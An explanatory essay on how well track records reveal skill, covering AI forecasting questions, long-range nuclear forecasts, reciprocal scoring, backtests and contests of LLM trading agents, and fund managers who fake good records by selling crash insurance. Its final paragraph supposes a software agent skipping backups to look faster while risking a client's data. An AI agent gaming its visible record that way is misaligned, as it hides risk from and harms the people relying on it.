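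*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looks at 41 questions on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, about when something in AI would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than predicted, so judging by these alone, users seem to have predicted dates that were too late. The paper then includes the questions that were still open. Users had given 11 of the 41 at least a 25% chance of resolving by the time of the study. Even using the bottom of each probability range, about six of those 11 should have resolved, but only four had. If anything, users had expected things too soon, though 11 questions are too few to be sure.

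Backtests of language models can have the same flaw. If a developer in 2025 collects only resolved questions, any question about whether something will happen by 2040 has almost certainly resolved yes, so a model could work out the answer without any foresight.

The tournament's Olympiad question may be mildly affected by this bias. Forecasters predicted the year in which AI would win gold, so the question was resolved by 2025 only because AI systems succeeded. If the systems had failed, the superforecasters' doubts would have looked sensible so far, but they might have received no credit because the question would still have been open.

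### Short deadlines and rare events

Scoring only questions with short deadlines removes that bias but can introduce the opposite one. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who says 0% on a one-year question has an expected Brier score of 0.0100, and one who correctly says 1% has an expected score of 0.0099. Across 38 independent questions like this, there is a 68% chance that no disaster happens and the forecaster who said 0% scores better. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the same yearly risk adds up to about 54%. A forecaster who still says 0% then has an expected score of 0.54, against 0.25 for one who says 54%.

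Something like this happened in the tournament. Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Forecasting Research Institute staff attribute this partly to quantities that changed slowly and to unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians showed only weak signs of beating the no-change rule and did not beat the trend rule.

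### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Old forecasts could show whether short-range accuracy extends to long-range forecasts, but few are usable. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that many were too imprecise to judge. Open Philanthropy adds that others may depend on figures nobody reliably measures any more.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports on a rare set of precise long-range predictions. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. By 2022 the researchers could score every answer.

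| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

When the nuclear forecasts were scored after five years, the no-change rule did as well as the experts and slightly better than the non-experts. Over 25 years it did worse than both groups. The experts did better than the non-experts at all three horizons. On the border forecasts, expertise made no difference at any horizon.

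In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues suggest why. Specialists can check whether a country has the known things it needs to build a bomb, but borders change in too many ways for general knowledge to help much. The reply also gives the chance that a forecaster rated a country that went nuclear as more likely to do so than one that did not. For the experts, it fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, and for the others, from 0.93 to 0.89.

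### How far the record can stretch

Tetlock and colleagues call people who believe in some long-range forecasting skill Meliorists and those who don't Skeptics. Meliorists can point out that the forecasters who led early on nuclear weapons questions were still leading after 25 years. They also argue that giving a good record no weight requires certainty that the past is no longer informative. The language models that won at short range and lost at long range did so where a growth trend broke, which seldom happens with slow-moving quantities.

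Skeptics object that the researchers chose slow-moving quantities to give forecasters a chance, which Tetlock and colleagues concede. They also object that many questions were easy, since nobody needed special knowledge to rule out a Swedish nuclear weapon. The experts still led when the researchers kept only India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that did go nuclear. That check is weak because selecting questions by their answer rewards anyone who gave high probabilities, just as early resolution does. The experts also led in a wider, more convincing check that included Iran, Iraq and Libya, which never tested a weapon.

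Three countries is still a very small sample. The main statistical comparison uses 126 combinations of candidate, survey year and horizon, but Pakistan's 1998 tests alone account for five of the ten yes outcomes, so the margin of error is wider than it would be for 126 independent cases.

A single event could also have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the risk of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No such attack came, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had come before 2007, the experts' Brier score across the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Nobody knows how lucky the experts were, since even if the true risk had been 5% every year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without an attack.

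Tetlock and colleagues extrapolated the growth in error beyond 25 years and found that the proliferation experts would still beat a forecaster who always says 50%, even a century out. But the extrapolation is based on only three horizons, and always saying 50% is easy to beat when only 12% of the candidates went nuclear in 25 years. We can't yet tell from the record which group is better at forecasting the risk of nuclear war. Choosing between them makes little difference, though, because the experts and the other forecasters gave nearly the same estimates for 50 years (29% and 30%) and for 100 years (40% and 42%).

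The study is good evidence that long-range forecasting skill is possible. It gives much less reason to trust a tournament's early leaders on human extinction, which has no past cases to learn from. Better-chosen short-range questions might help. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. In effect, the two groups chose their own surrogate outcomes by looking together for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates most.

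### Scoring forecasters against each other

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring, a way to score forecasts without waiting for the event. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into separate teams, and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. Forecasters who expect the other team to search carefully for the truth have a reason to do the same.

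*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) shows how much depends on that expectation. In one example, three people guess how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They would say 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say 0, none of them gains by changing their answer, so laziness is stable. But if they know that one of them always does the serious work, and they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, 500 million is the only answer that can win.

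The method did well in a randomised test. In early June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as oil prices and vaccinations. They offered one group prizes for accuracy, a second group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third group prizes that did not depend on their forecasts. The first two groups' middle estimates were about equally accurate, and both beat the third group's. Across the full range of percentiles, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy. The test has the same limitation as the tournament, because its questions resolved within a month and the method is meant for questions that take a lifetime to resolve.

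Reciprocal scoring does not penalize either team when both make the same mistake. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues had two teams forecast American COVID-19 deaths under various policies. The teams agreed closely on which policies would save the most lives in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters' median for total deaths that year was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and nearly 317,000 people had died by late September. The policy ranking may be sounder than the totals, because an error in the total can partly cancel out when policies are compared.

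A forecaster who spotted the mistake would have had a financial reason to keep quiet. Someone who expected 380,000 deaths, but thought the other team would say 280,000, would have earned the most by reporting 280,000. In a survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, although the average difference was only about 15%.

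Karger and colleagues' remedy is to recruit forecasters with such good records that nobody expects them to be biased. But superforecasters had good records in 2022, and they gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. A superforecaster who believed the chance was 30%, but whose forecast was scored against those of other superforecasters, would have done best by saying about 2%. Where skilled groups disagree, the organiser's choice of panel can decide the answer. On the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, a forecaster would earn the most by saying about 20% if the panel were the concerned group and 0.12% if it were the sceptics.

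## Trading agents tested over weeks and over decades

A trader gets results every day, but prices fluctuate so much that a few months of profit are weak evidence of skill. Even so, most tests of trading agents built on language models are short. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists seven agents with a stated test period. Five of the tests lasted a year or less and covered between three and 30 shares.

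Li and colleagues built a backtesting system called FINSABER and used it to retest two agents with public code, FinMem and FinAgent. FinMem gives a language model a layered memory of past events, and FinAgent adds tools and chart reading.

### The same six months again

FinMem's published test ran from 6 October 2022 to 10 April 2023. Li and colleagues repeated it over the same dates on four shares, using two different OpenAI models.

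| Return over six months | Tesla | Netflix | Amazon | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinMem, as published | 61.8% | 36.4% | 4.9% | 23.3% | 31.6% |
| FinMem with GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% | 32.5% | 2.8% | −7.1% | 12.0% |
| FinMem with GPT-4o | 5.3% | 16.2% | −20.1% | 12.8% | 3.6% |
| Buying and holding | −20.5% | 43.1% | −13.3% | 21.2% | 7.6% |

Every row uses the same scoring window, yet the published lead of 24 percentage points over buying and holding shrinks to 4 with GPT-4o-mini and becomes a deficit of 4 with GPT-4o. The choice of model probably explains part of the difference. Fees may explain more of it, because earlier studies didn't report their exact trading costs, so Li and colleagues assumed a broker's standard rate.

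Chance also affects an agent's results. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran the same models several times, and two runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average. Wang's agents could spread their money over ten stocks, so the results of an agent that trades only Microsoft would probably vary more.

### Two more months

In an appendix to the FINSABER paper, Li and colleagues give FinMem's return on Microsoft as −22% when the test continues to 10 June 2023, a figure they copied from a paper about a rival agent, FinCon. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, wrongly present the drop from +23% to −22% as the result of a controlled retest by FINSABER.

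The two figures cannot come from the same run. An account that was up 23.3% in April and down 22.0% in June would have lost 37% in between, but the −22% run never fell more than 29% from a peak, so it was up at most 10.5% in April. Microsoft's shares also rose over the two added months, so the market did not cause the loss.

The appendix has better evidence about the window, from six simple trading rules that Li and colleagues ran themselves over both periods. Apart from a one-day difference in the start, the two tests differed only in their closing date. On Microsoft, a rule called Bollinger Bands, which trades on how far a price is from its recent average, had made 31.6% by 10 April, against 21.2% for buying and holding. It made nothing more by 10 June, and buying and holding overtook it with 32.6%. The leader among the six rules also changed on Amazon, but not on Tesla or Netflix.

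### Twenty years and a wider choice of shares

Li and colleagues then tested the agents on the same four shares from 2004, or the earliest date with data, to the start of 2024. They used overlapping two-year windows and averaged the results. With the model and fees unchanged, FinMem's lead over buying and holding Tesla fell from 40 points in the original six months to about 4 points a year. It trailed buying and holding Netflix in both tests.

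All four companies are famous partly because their shares did well, and an investor in 2004 could not have known to choose them. To remove this advantage, FINSABER randomly picks five stocks each year from the companies in the S&P 500 at the time, including ones that later left the stock exchange. The agent trades each stock for a year. A second version of the test picks stocks with strong recent gains.

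| Average annual return | Buying and holding | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 37.8% | 42.2% | 59.8% |
| Netflix | 23.9% | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| Random shares | 6.7% | −0.1% | 4.5% |
| Shares with strong recent gains | 9.9% | 3.6% | 14.0% |

The choice of shares greatly affects returns even for someone who never trades. Buying and holding the four famous shares earned an average of 22% a year, about 15 points more than buying and holding random ones, though the comparison is rough because the tests on random shares used one-year windows. A high return on famous shares is therefore weak evidence of an agent's skill unless it is compared with the return from buying and holding the same shares.

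On randomly chosen shares, both agents did worse than buying and holding, by a margin that chance would not easily explain. The statistical tests may overstate how certain this is, since shares tend to rise and fall together within a year. Both agents beat buying and holding on Tesla, but neither lead was distinguishable from luck.

The effect of trading costs is harder to isolate because Li and colleagues do not report the same runs without fees. FinMem paid five to nine times as much in commissions as FinAgent, which is consistent with FinMem's lower returns. Nguyen and Pham estimate that if buying and selling a share costs 0.1% to 0.2% in total, an agent that trades daily can lose 25 to 50 percentage points of return a year.

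### How long a record needs to be

The usual measure of a trading record is the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above what cash would have earned, divided by the standard deviation of the returns, both expressed per year. A strategy that beats cash by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

Let m be the average yearly return above cash, s its standard deviation and Y the number of years. The standard error of the average is s/√Y. The t-statistic, which counts how many standard errors the average is above zero, is therefore

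t = m ÷ (s/√Y) = Sharpe ratio × √Y

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of at least 2 before they rule out luck. A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs (2/0.5)² = 16 years to reach that on average, and about half of such traders would still fall short after 16 years. It takes four years with a true ratio of 1 and one year with a ratio of 2.

FinMem's published Sharpe ratio on Microsoft was 1.44, which gives a t-statistic of about 1.0 over six months. Its highest, on Tesla, was 2.68, which gives a t-statistic of 1.9. Even taken at face value, these results were weak evidence that FinMem could beat cash.

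Wang's data agree well with the formula. For a Sharpe ratio measured over one year, the formula gives a standard error of about 1, and so a 95% interval about 3.9 wide. Wang estimated the intervals by resampling each run's daily returns, and their median width was 3.9.

It can take even longer to tell which of two traders is better. Suppose their true annual Sharpe ratios are 0.5 and 0.3, and their returns are equally volatile. If the returns are independent, the difference between them has a Sharpe ratio of 0.2/√2, or about 0.14, and a scorer needs 200 years of data to reach a t-statistic of 2. If the returns have a correlation of 0.9, because both traders hold similar shares, most of the noise cancels and 20 years are enough.

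The formula also works poorly for a trader whose strategy carries a small risk of a huge loss, which some managers hide on purpose.

### Choosing the window afterwards

These calculations assume that the scorer chose the window before seeing the results. Twenty years contain 40 separate half-years. If a trader has no skill, the Sharpe ratio for each half-year varies around zero with a standard error of √2, or about 1.4. On average, the best of the 40 will be about 2.2 standard errors above zero. That is a Sharpe ratio of about 3, higher than any in FinMem's published test for these four shares. The chance that at least one half-year has a t-statistic above 2 is 1 − 0.977⁴⁰, or about 60%. Letting the window start on any day makes the best result even higher.

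Li and colleagues suspect that some developers chose test periods that made their agents look good, but don't show that any did. Results can also be inflated without deliberate selection. If 40 teams each test a worthless agent over a different half-year, and only the teams with good results publish, the published agents will all look impressive.

Public contests have a similar problem, because the winner gets the attention. ThinkAdvisor carried a Bloomberg article in 2026 about a blogger's survey of 11 trading contests for AI models. Every contest had at least one model that made money, but the median model made money in only two.

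### Seventeen days of cryptocurrency trading

The best-known of these contests is Alpha Arena, run by the research firm Nof1. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the rules of the first season, which ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Six models each received $10,000 in real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices and other market figures, but no news, and decided whether to trade.

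The models could also borrow to make larger bets. In Nof1's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an account worth $12,296 and held positions worth about $91,000, so a 1% fall in prices would have cost it about 7% of the account. It was up 23% after 56 hours but finished the contest down at least 31%.

The table compares the balances implied by the gains and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* with the balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The two reports agree on the top two models but not on the others.

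| Final balance | Protos | ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

The reports rank Grok and Gemini in opposite order. They may have used figures from slightly different moments, which would matter for accounts with so much borrowed money. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%, in line with Protos.

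The lead also changed during the contest. *Why GPT‑5 Lost 72% While Chinese AI Models Gained 32%* (ShiZhen AI, 2025) puts Qwen ahead of DeepSeek on 23 October, with $13,242 against $12,246. Protos reports that both had doubled their money by 27 October. ForkLog reports that DeepSeek led at one point with a profit of more than $13,000 but then lost nearly all of it, and quotes a post by Nof1's founder saying that Qwen pulled ahead at the very end. If the contest had closed a week earlier, both models would have looked highly skilled, and DeepSeek might have won.

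A 17-day record needs a Sharpe ratio above 9 to reach a t-statistic of 2. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, checked the leaders' results against simulated traders who bought and sold the same coins at random, with similar borrowing and trading frequency. About 10% of them did as well as the best model had done by the middle of the contest. If six such traders were independent, the chance that at least one would do that well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The real chance is probably somewhat lower, because traders in the same coins often win and lose together.

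Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck and listed the small sample and the short test among the contest's flaws. It did not claim to have found the best trader. Fees also had a large effect on the outcome. Qwen paid $1,654 in fees, according to Protos, and ended with a profit of $2,232.

The next contest, season 1.5, produced a very different ranking. It opened on 19 November 2025, according to Struct, and officially closed on 3 December, according to Aigazine. Eight models traded American technology shares in four separate competitions, starting each with $10,000. ThinkAdvisor reports that only six of the 32 accounts made a profit. Grok 4.20, a newcomer, came first with a gain of about 12%. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek v3.1, the only models to make money in season 1, were both down about 40% in the balances Aigazine gives from shortly after the close.

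Nof1 changed the market and the instructions as well as the dates. But both models went from a profit to a large loss, so season 1 was a poor guide even to the next month's contest.

### Skill or market exposure

Anyone who holds shares in a rising market can get a high t-statistic for returns above cash, so a high t-statistic does not prove skill. TradingAgents, another published agent, had Sharpe ratios of 5.6 to 8.2 over three months, which correspond to t-statistics of 2.8 to 4.1. Nguyen and Pham point out that it was trading Apple, Alphabet and Amazon during a rally.

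Analysts separate the two with a regression:

trader's return − cash return = α + β × (market return − cash return) + noise

Beta (β) measures how strongly the trader's returns follow the market. A trader who keeps half their money in an index fund and half in cash has a beta of 0.5. Alpha (α) is the average return that this exposure doesn't explain, and people often treat it as a measure of skill. Li and colleagues found no statistically significant alpha for either agent. The largest was FinAgent's 6.6% a year on shares with strong recent gains, and chance could easily have produced it.

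Wang's November 2026 study tests newer models and controls more carefully for what they could have known. Six models traded shares in 56 large American companies throughout 2020, throughout 2022 and from January to November 2026, for a total of 91 runs. The models saw each headline only after its publication time. The regression included the market and three investing styles, such as favouring stocks that had recently risen.

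No run had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, exposure to the market and to the three styles accounted for 78% of the return.

Exposure can reverse a ranking without any difference in skill. The table uses runs in which Wang hid the companies' names and the dates.

| | 2022 return | 2022 beta | 2026 return | 2026 beta |
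|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +1.4% | 0.01 | +2.4% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.4% | 0.46 | +6.3% | 0.70 |
| S&P 500 fund | −18.6% | 1 | +12.1% | 1 |

Haiku's returns barely followed the market in 2022, so it avoided most of the fall, but its low exposure in 2026 made it miss most of the rise. A scorer who looked only at 2022 would rank Haiku above Gemini and both above the index fund, while one who looked only at 2026 would reverse the order. The 2026 gap between the two models is smaller than the typical difference between two runs of the same model, so their switch in rank could be chance. But all six models lost less than the fund on average in 2022 and trailed it in 2026, because they kept about half their money in cash.

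A single run is weak evidence of whether a model has a small amount of skill. Wang's estimates of alpha from a one-year record have a standard error of about 7.2%, so a model with a true alpha of 2% a year would need about 52 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. The average over all the runs is stronger evidence. Wang also compared each of 9,101 trades with the same trade in a random company from the same sector. The average run ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices, and a model with no skill would rank at the 50th. All six models were small or mid-sized and had no instructions about trading style, so a stronger model or a better-designed agent might do better.

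### Whether old markets are a fair test

Developers who prefer short, recent tests can reply that markets change. Li and colleagues themselves mention pairs trading, which bets that two shares that normally move together will do so again. One study tested it on 40 years of prices, and later researchers who extended the data to 48 years found that it had become less profitable. An agent's average since 2004 could likewise be a poor guide to how it will perform next year.

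Twenty years can also contain very few examples of the conditions that matter most. FinMem's average Sharpe ratio was −0.97 in years when the S&P 500 fell by at least 20%, against −0.28 for buying and holding. But 2008 was the only clear example of such a year, so the comparison is mostly evidence about one crash.

The models change even faster than the markets. FINSABER's long tests used GPT-4o-mini, which is now far behind the best models. A model used for a year must have a true Sharpe ratio of about 2 for its live record to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

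Backtesting a new model on old markets gives a longer record, but the model's training data may include what happened. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training cutoff, its guesses had no clear relation to the actual moves. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which trading agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51 to 62% once the test moved past the training cutoff.

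Li and colleagues argue that any such knowledge would have helped the agents, which makes their poor results more convincing. They are probably right, though knowing about a company doesn't always help. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment with GPT-3.5 in which removing company names from old headlines improved the returns, apparently because the model's general knowledge of the companies distracted it.

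A long backtest is therefore better for rejecting an agent than for recommending one. If an agent cannot beat buying and holding in years that its training data may cover, there is little reason to expect it to do so in other years. If it does, the scorer still has to determine whether the result came from good trading or from memorization.

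## How a fund manager without skill can build a good record

A strategy that wins a little in most months and very rarely loses everything can have an excellent Sharpe ratio for years, because the ratio reflects only losses that have already happened. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners to demonstrate this. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds that usually report their returns to clients but often don't disclose their holdings.

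### Selling insurance against a crash

Lo's imaginary fund sold put options on the S&P 500 every month from 1992 to 1999, at real market prices. A put pays its owner if the index ends below a set level, called the strike, so investors buy puts as insurance against a fall. The seller keeps the price of the option and pays out only if the index ends below the strike. The fund's puts had strikes about 7% below the index and expired within three months.

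The fund began with $10 million in December 1991, when the index stood at 387. It sold 2,300 put contracts with a strike of 360 and received about $1.06 million for them. A month later the index had risen to 419 and the puts had lost three-quarters of their value, which gave the fund a profit of $805,000.

| January 1992 to December 1999 | Lo's fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Final value of $1 | $27.20 | $3.67 |
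| Months with a loss, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

A Sharpe ratio of 1.94 over eight years gives a t-statistic of 5.5, far above the usual threshold of 2. But those first contracts would have cost the fund $230,000 for every point the index ended below 360. If the index had ended at 312, about 19% below its December level, the fund would have had nothing left. The S&P 500 had fallen about 20% in one day in October 1987.

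No crash of that size happened in Lo's eight years. The closest came in August and September 1998, when the fund lost 32% and the index lost 14%. The fund then gained 56% in the next two months, so a client who looked at the record in December might well have concluded that the fund could survive a bad market.

Selling this kind of insurance can be a sensible business. Lo points out that reinsurers do it, but they know the odds and keep reserves to match. A client who sees only monthly returns has no practical way to work them out. Lo calculates that estimating a 5% annual chance of disaster with a standard error of one percentage point takes 475 years of data (0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01²).

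### A fair bet that looks like skill

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) works out how far a manager can take this. Suppose a manager with no skill has $100 million and wants to report a 10% gain. For simplicity, assume that cash earns no interest. The manager sells options that will pay out $110 million in total if the index is below a certain level on a certain day, and chooses the level so that the options sell for $10 million, one-eleventh of the payout. The fund now holds $110 million.

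If the index stays above the level, the fund keeps all of it. If not, the fund pays out all of it and closes. At a fair price the chance of keeping the money is 10/11, or 1/1.1, so the fund's expected value is still $100 million. The manager has added nothing, but the client will probably see a 10% gain. When the manager repeats the bet every year, the chance of T unbroken years is

(1/1.1)ᵀ = 1.1⁻ᵀ

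| Years scored | Chance of an unbroken record | Value of $100 million if unbroken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | $110 million |
| 5 | 62% | $161 million |
| 10 | 39% | $259 million |
| 20 | 15% | $673 million |

Out of 100 such managers, about 62 would have a perfect five-year record. The same method can copy the record of any skilled manager who never falls behind the benchmark. If the skilled manager multiplies the fund by x₁, x₂, … relative to the benchmark, an unskilled one can report the same figures with a probability of at least 1/(x₁ × x₂ × …), without knowing how the skilled one makes money. This is a minimum because Foster and Young assume that shares earn more than cash on average, so the options pay out no more often than their price implies.

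A fake record can fluctuate like a real one. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) describes a manager who adds random variation to monthly gains that average about 0.33%. The returns look like those of an ordinary successful fund, and the scheme has a 37% chance of lasting 25 years. A cruder fake, which gained 2% every six months, had a t-statistic of 17 on an ordinary t-test, compared with 3.9 for Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company.

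A good record should therefore change a client's mind only slightly. If skilled managers always gain 10%, each unbroken year multiplies the odds that a manager is skilled by 1.1. Five such years raise the probability from 50% to 62%, or from 10% to 15% if only one manager in ten is skilled. Noe and Young (2012) calculate in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector* that a client who starts at 50% and sees an 8% gain every year needs about 38 years to become 95% sure.

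Foster, Stine and Young propose a test that allows for losses nobody has seen yet. A dollar invested with an unskilled manager has an expected value of at most $1 after adjusting for the market, so the chance that it grows to $20 or more is at most 1 in 20. To rule out luck at the 5% level, a fund must therefore grow twentyfold relative to the market, which takes about 31 years if it beats the market by 10% a year. In their data, the fake fund fails this test (p = 0.14) and Berkshire passes (p = 0.013). A more powerful version of the test gives Berkshire a p-value of about 0.001, but if Berkshire was chosen as the best of 500 shares, the p-value corrected for that selection is 0.475.

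The scorer must also fix the closing date in advance. In one example, a fund doubles its exposure to American shares from 1926 to mid-1968, then bets against them just as heavily until 2010. Its beta over the whole period is zero, so a regression shows no link to the market. By 1968 the fund had grown 226-fold only because shares had risen, and anyone who judged it by its highest value along the way would have mistaken this growth for skill.

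### Paying for results

Foster and Young prove that clients who can't trust records can't rely on pay to discourage unskilled managers either, if the contract depends only on returns and never takes money from the manager. They measure each manager's expected fee as a share of the fund's expected value. If a skilled manager turns $100 million into $110 million and earns a fee F, the share is F/110. An unskilled manager who copies this result earns F with probability 1/1.1, and the fund's expected value is $100 million, so the share is (F/1.1)/100, which is also F/110.

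The skilled manager still earns more in dollars, because the fund really grows. The table assumes a $100 million fund, no interest, and a bonus of 20% of gains, which the client pays from money outside the fund.

| Expected bonuses | Skilled | Unskilled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years, paid yearly | $12.2 million | $9.1 million |
| 5 years, paid at the end | $12.2 million | $7.6 million |
| 10 years, paid yearly | $31.9 million | $18.2 million |
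| 10 years, paid at the end | $31.9 million | $12.3 million |

Deferring the bonus for five years reduces the unskilled manager's expected pay by only about a sixth. A clawback, which makes the manager return earlier bonuses after a crash, has the same effect as deferral if it recovers everything. Both rules help more over longer periods, but even after ten years the unskilled manager's expected pay is $12.3 million, despite adding no value. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), the published version of this work, concludes that the problem remains substantial under deferred pay, clawbacks and outright penalties.

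One figure in the earlier paper makes the case against deferral look stronger than it is. In a ten-year example with interest and yearly fees, Foster and Young say the expected value of a deferred bonus is $43.3 million. But $43.3 million is the bonus if the fund survives, and the chance of that is 38.6%, so the expected bonus is about $16.7 million.

Many funds pay a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak, a rule called a high-water mark. The faked fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses, so the rule doesn't block any bonuses before then. Clients can also require managers to invest their own money in the fund. But the bet is fair, so the manager's stake breaks even on average and the fees are still a profit. A manager worried about losing the stake could cancel the risk with trades elsewhere.

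Foster and Young show that if the penalty for a crash is losing a deposit to the client, any deposit large enough to keep out risk-neutral unskilled managers keeps out skilled ones too. Suppose the bonus for a good year is $2 million. An unskilled manager has ten chances in eleven of gaining $2 million and one in eleven of losing the deposit, so it takes a deposit of $20 million to make the job unattractive. But a skilled manager could have earned 10% on that $20 million, so depositing it costs $2 million, the whole bonus.

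That argument assumes the penalty is money that sits idle. A fine or a ban takes nothing from a manager until the fund fails, and Noe and Young write that only severe personal penalties work. Such penalties would work best if skilled managers never had a bad year, as the theorem assumes. But good managers sometimes lose heavily through bad luck, and harsh penalties might drive them away too.

Foster and Young also assume that managers care about their average pay and not about how much it varies. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a cautious manager can reduce the variation by opening several funds that make independent bets. If enough unskilled managers enter the business, clients may lose confidence and withdraw their money from good and bad funds alike.

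Removing the reason to gamble is easier than keeping unskilled managers out. In *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018) study someone who can freely add risk to their results without changing the average. If that person is indifferent to risk and cannot lose more than their pay, the employer's best contract pays a fixed share of output. An unskilled manager paid 2% of the fund's final value expects $2 million with or without the bet, while one paid 20% of the gains expects $1.8 million with the bet and nothing without it.

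A fixed share stops working if good records also attract new clients, because a manager who doubles the size of the fund doubles the fee. Hiring whichever adviser ranks first creates the same temptation to gamble, since finishing last is no worse than finishing second. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* explores long-term contracts in which cumulative performance determines when the manager gets paid.

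### A score that gambling cannot raise on average

*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2007) looks for a better score than the Sharpe ratio. The score should be a single number that doesn't depend on the size of the fund and is consistent with how markets set prices. A manager with no special information should not be able to expect a higher score by departing from the benchmark, but a manager with such information should.

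These conditions determine the form of the measure. It must rise with returns, and it must penalise a loss more than it rewards a gain of the same size, so that pure risk lowers the expected score. It must also treat each period separately. With a Sharpe ratio, a manager who was lucky early in the scoring window can protect the result by taking less risk for the rest of it. If each period counts separately, past luck gives no reason to change course. The formula is

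Θ = 1/[(1 − ρ)Δt] × ln{ (1/T) × Σ [(1 + rₜ)/(1 + cₜ)]^(1 − ρ) }

Here T is the number of periods, Δt is the length of each in years, rₜ is the fund's return and cₜ is the return on cash. ρ sets how heavily the score penalises risk. The scorer chooses it so that holding the benchmark gives an uninformed manager the best expected score, and 3 is a common choice. The result is the steady yearly log return above cash that would earn the same score.

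With ρ = 3, each year contributes the inverse square of the fund's growth relative to cash. A fund that beats cash by 10% every year contributes 1/1.1² per year and scores ln 1.1, or 9.5%. If it loses 90% relative to cash in the tenth year, that year contributes 1/0.1² = 100 and the ten-year score falls to about −119%, while a total loss would make the score minus infinity.

The expected score of the Foster and Young bet is therefore minus infinity, so a manager who wanted the best average score would never take it. But a scorer sees only one of the possible records. After five years, 62 of 100 unskilled managers would score 9.5%, the same as a skilled manager with the same returns. The formula uses only observed returns, so it cannot penalise a loss that has not happened. A client who hires the manager with the highest five-year score can still reward the gamble.

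### Where else the trick works

The argument applies only when an adviser can accept a small chance of a large loss in exchange for a visible gain, and the scorer sees only the results. Options make this exchange very easy for a fund manager, who can use them to choose almost any odds. Other advisers are limited to the shortcuts available in their work. For example, a software agent can finish every task a little sooner by never making backups, at the risk of eventually destroying a client's data. No market sets a fair price for that shortcut, so the hidden loss can be far larger than the value of the time saved.

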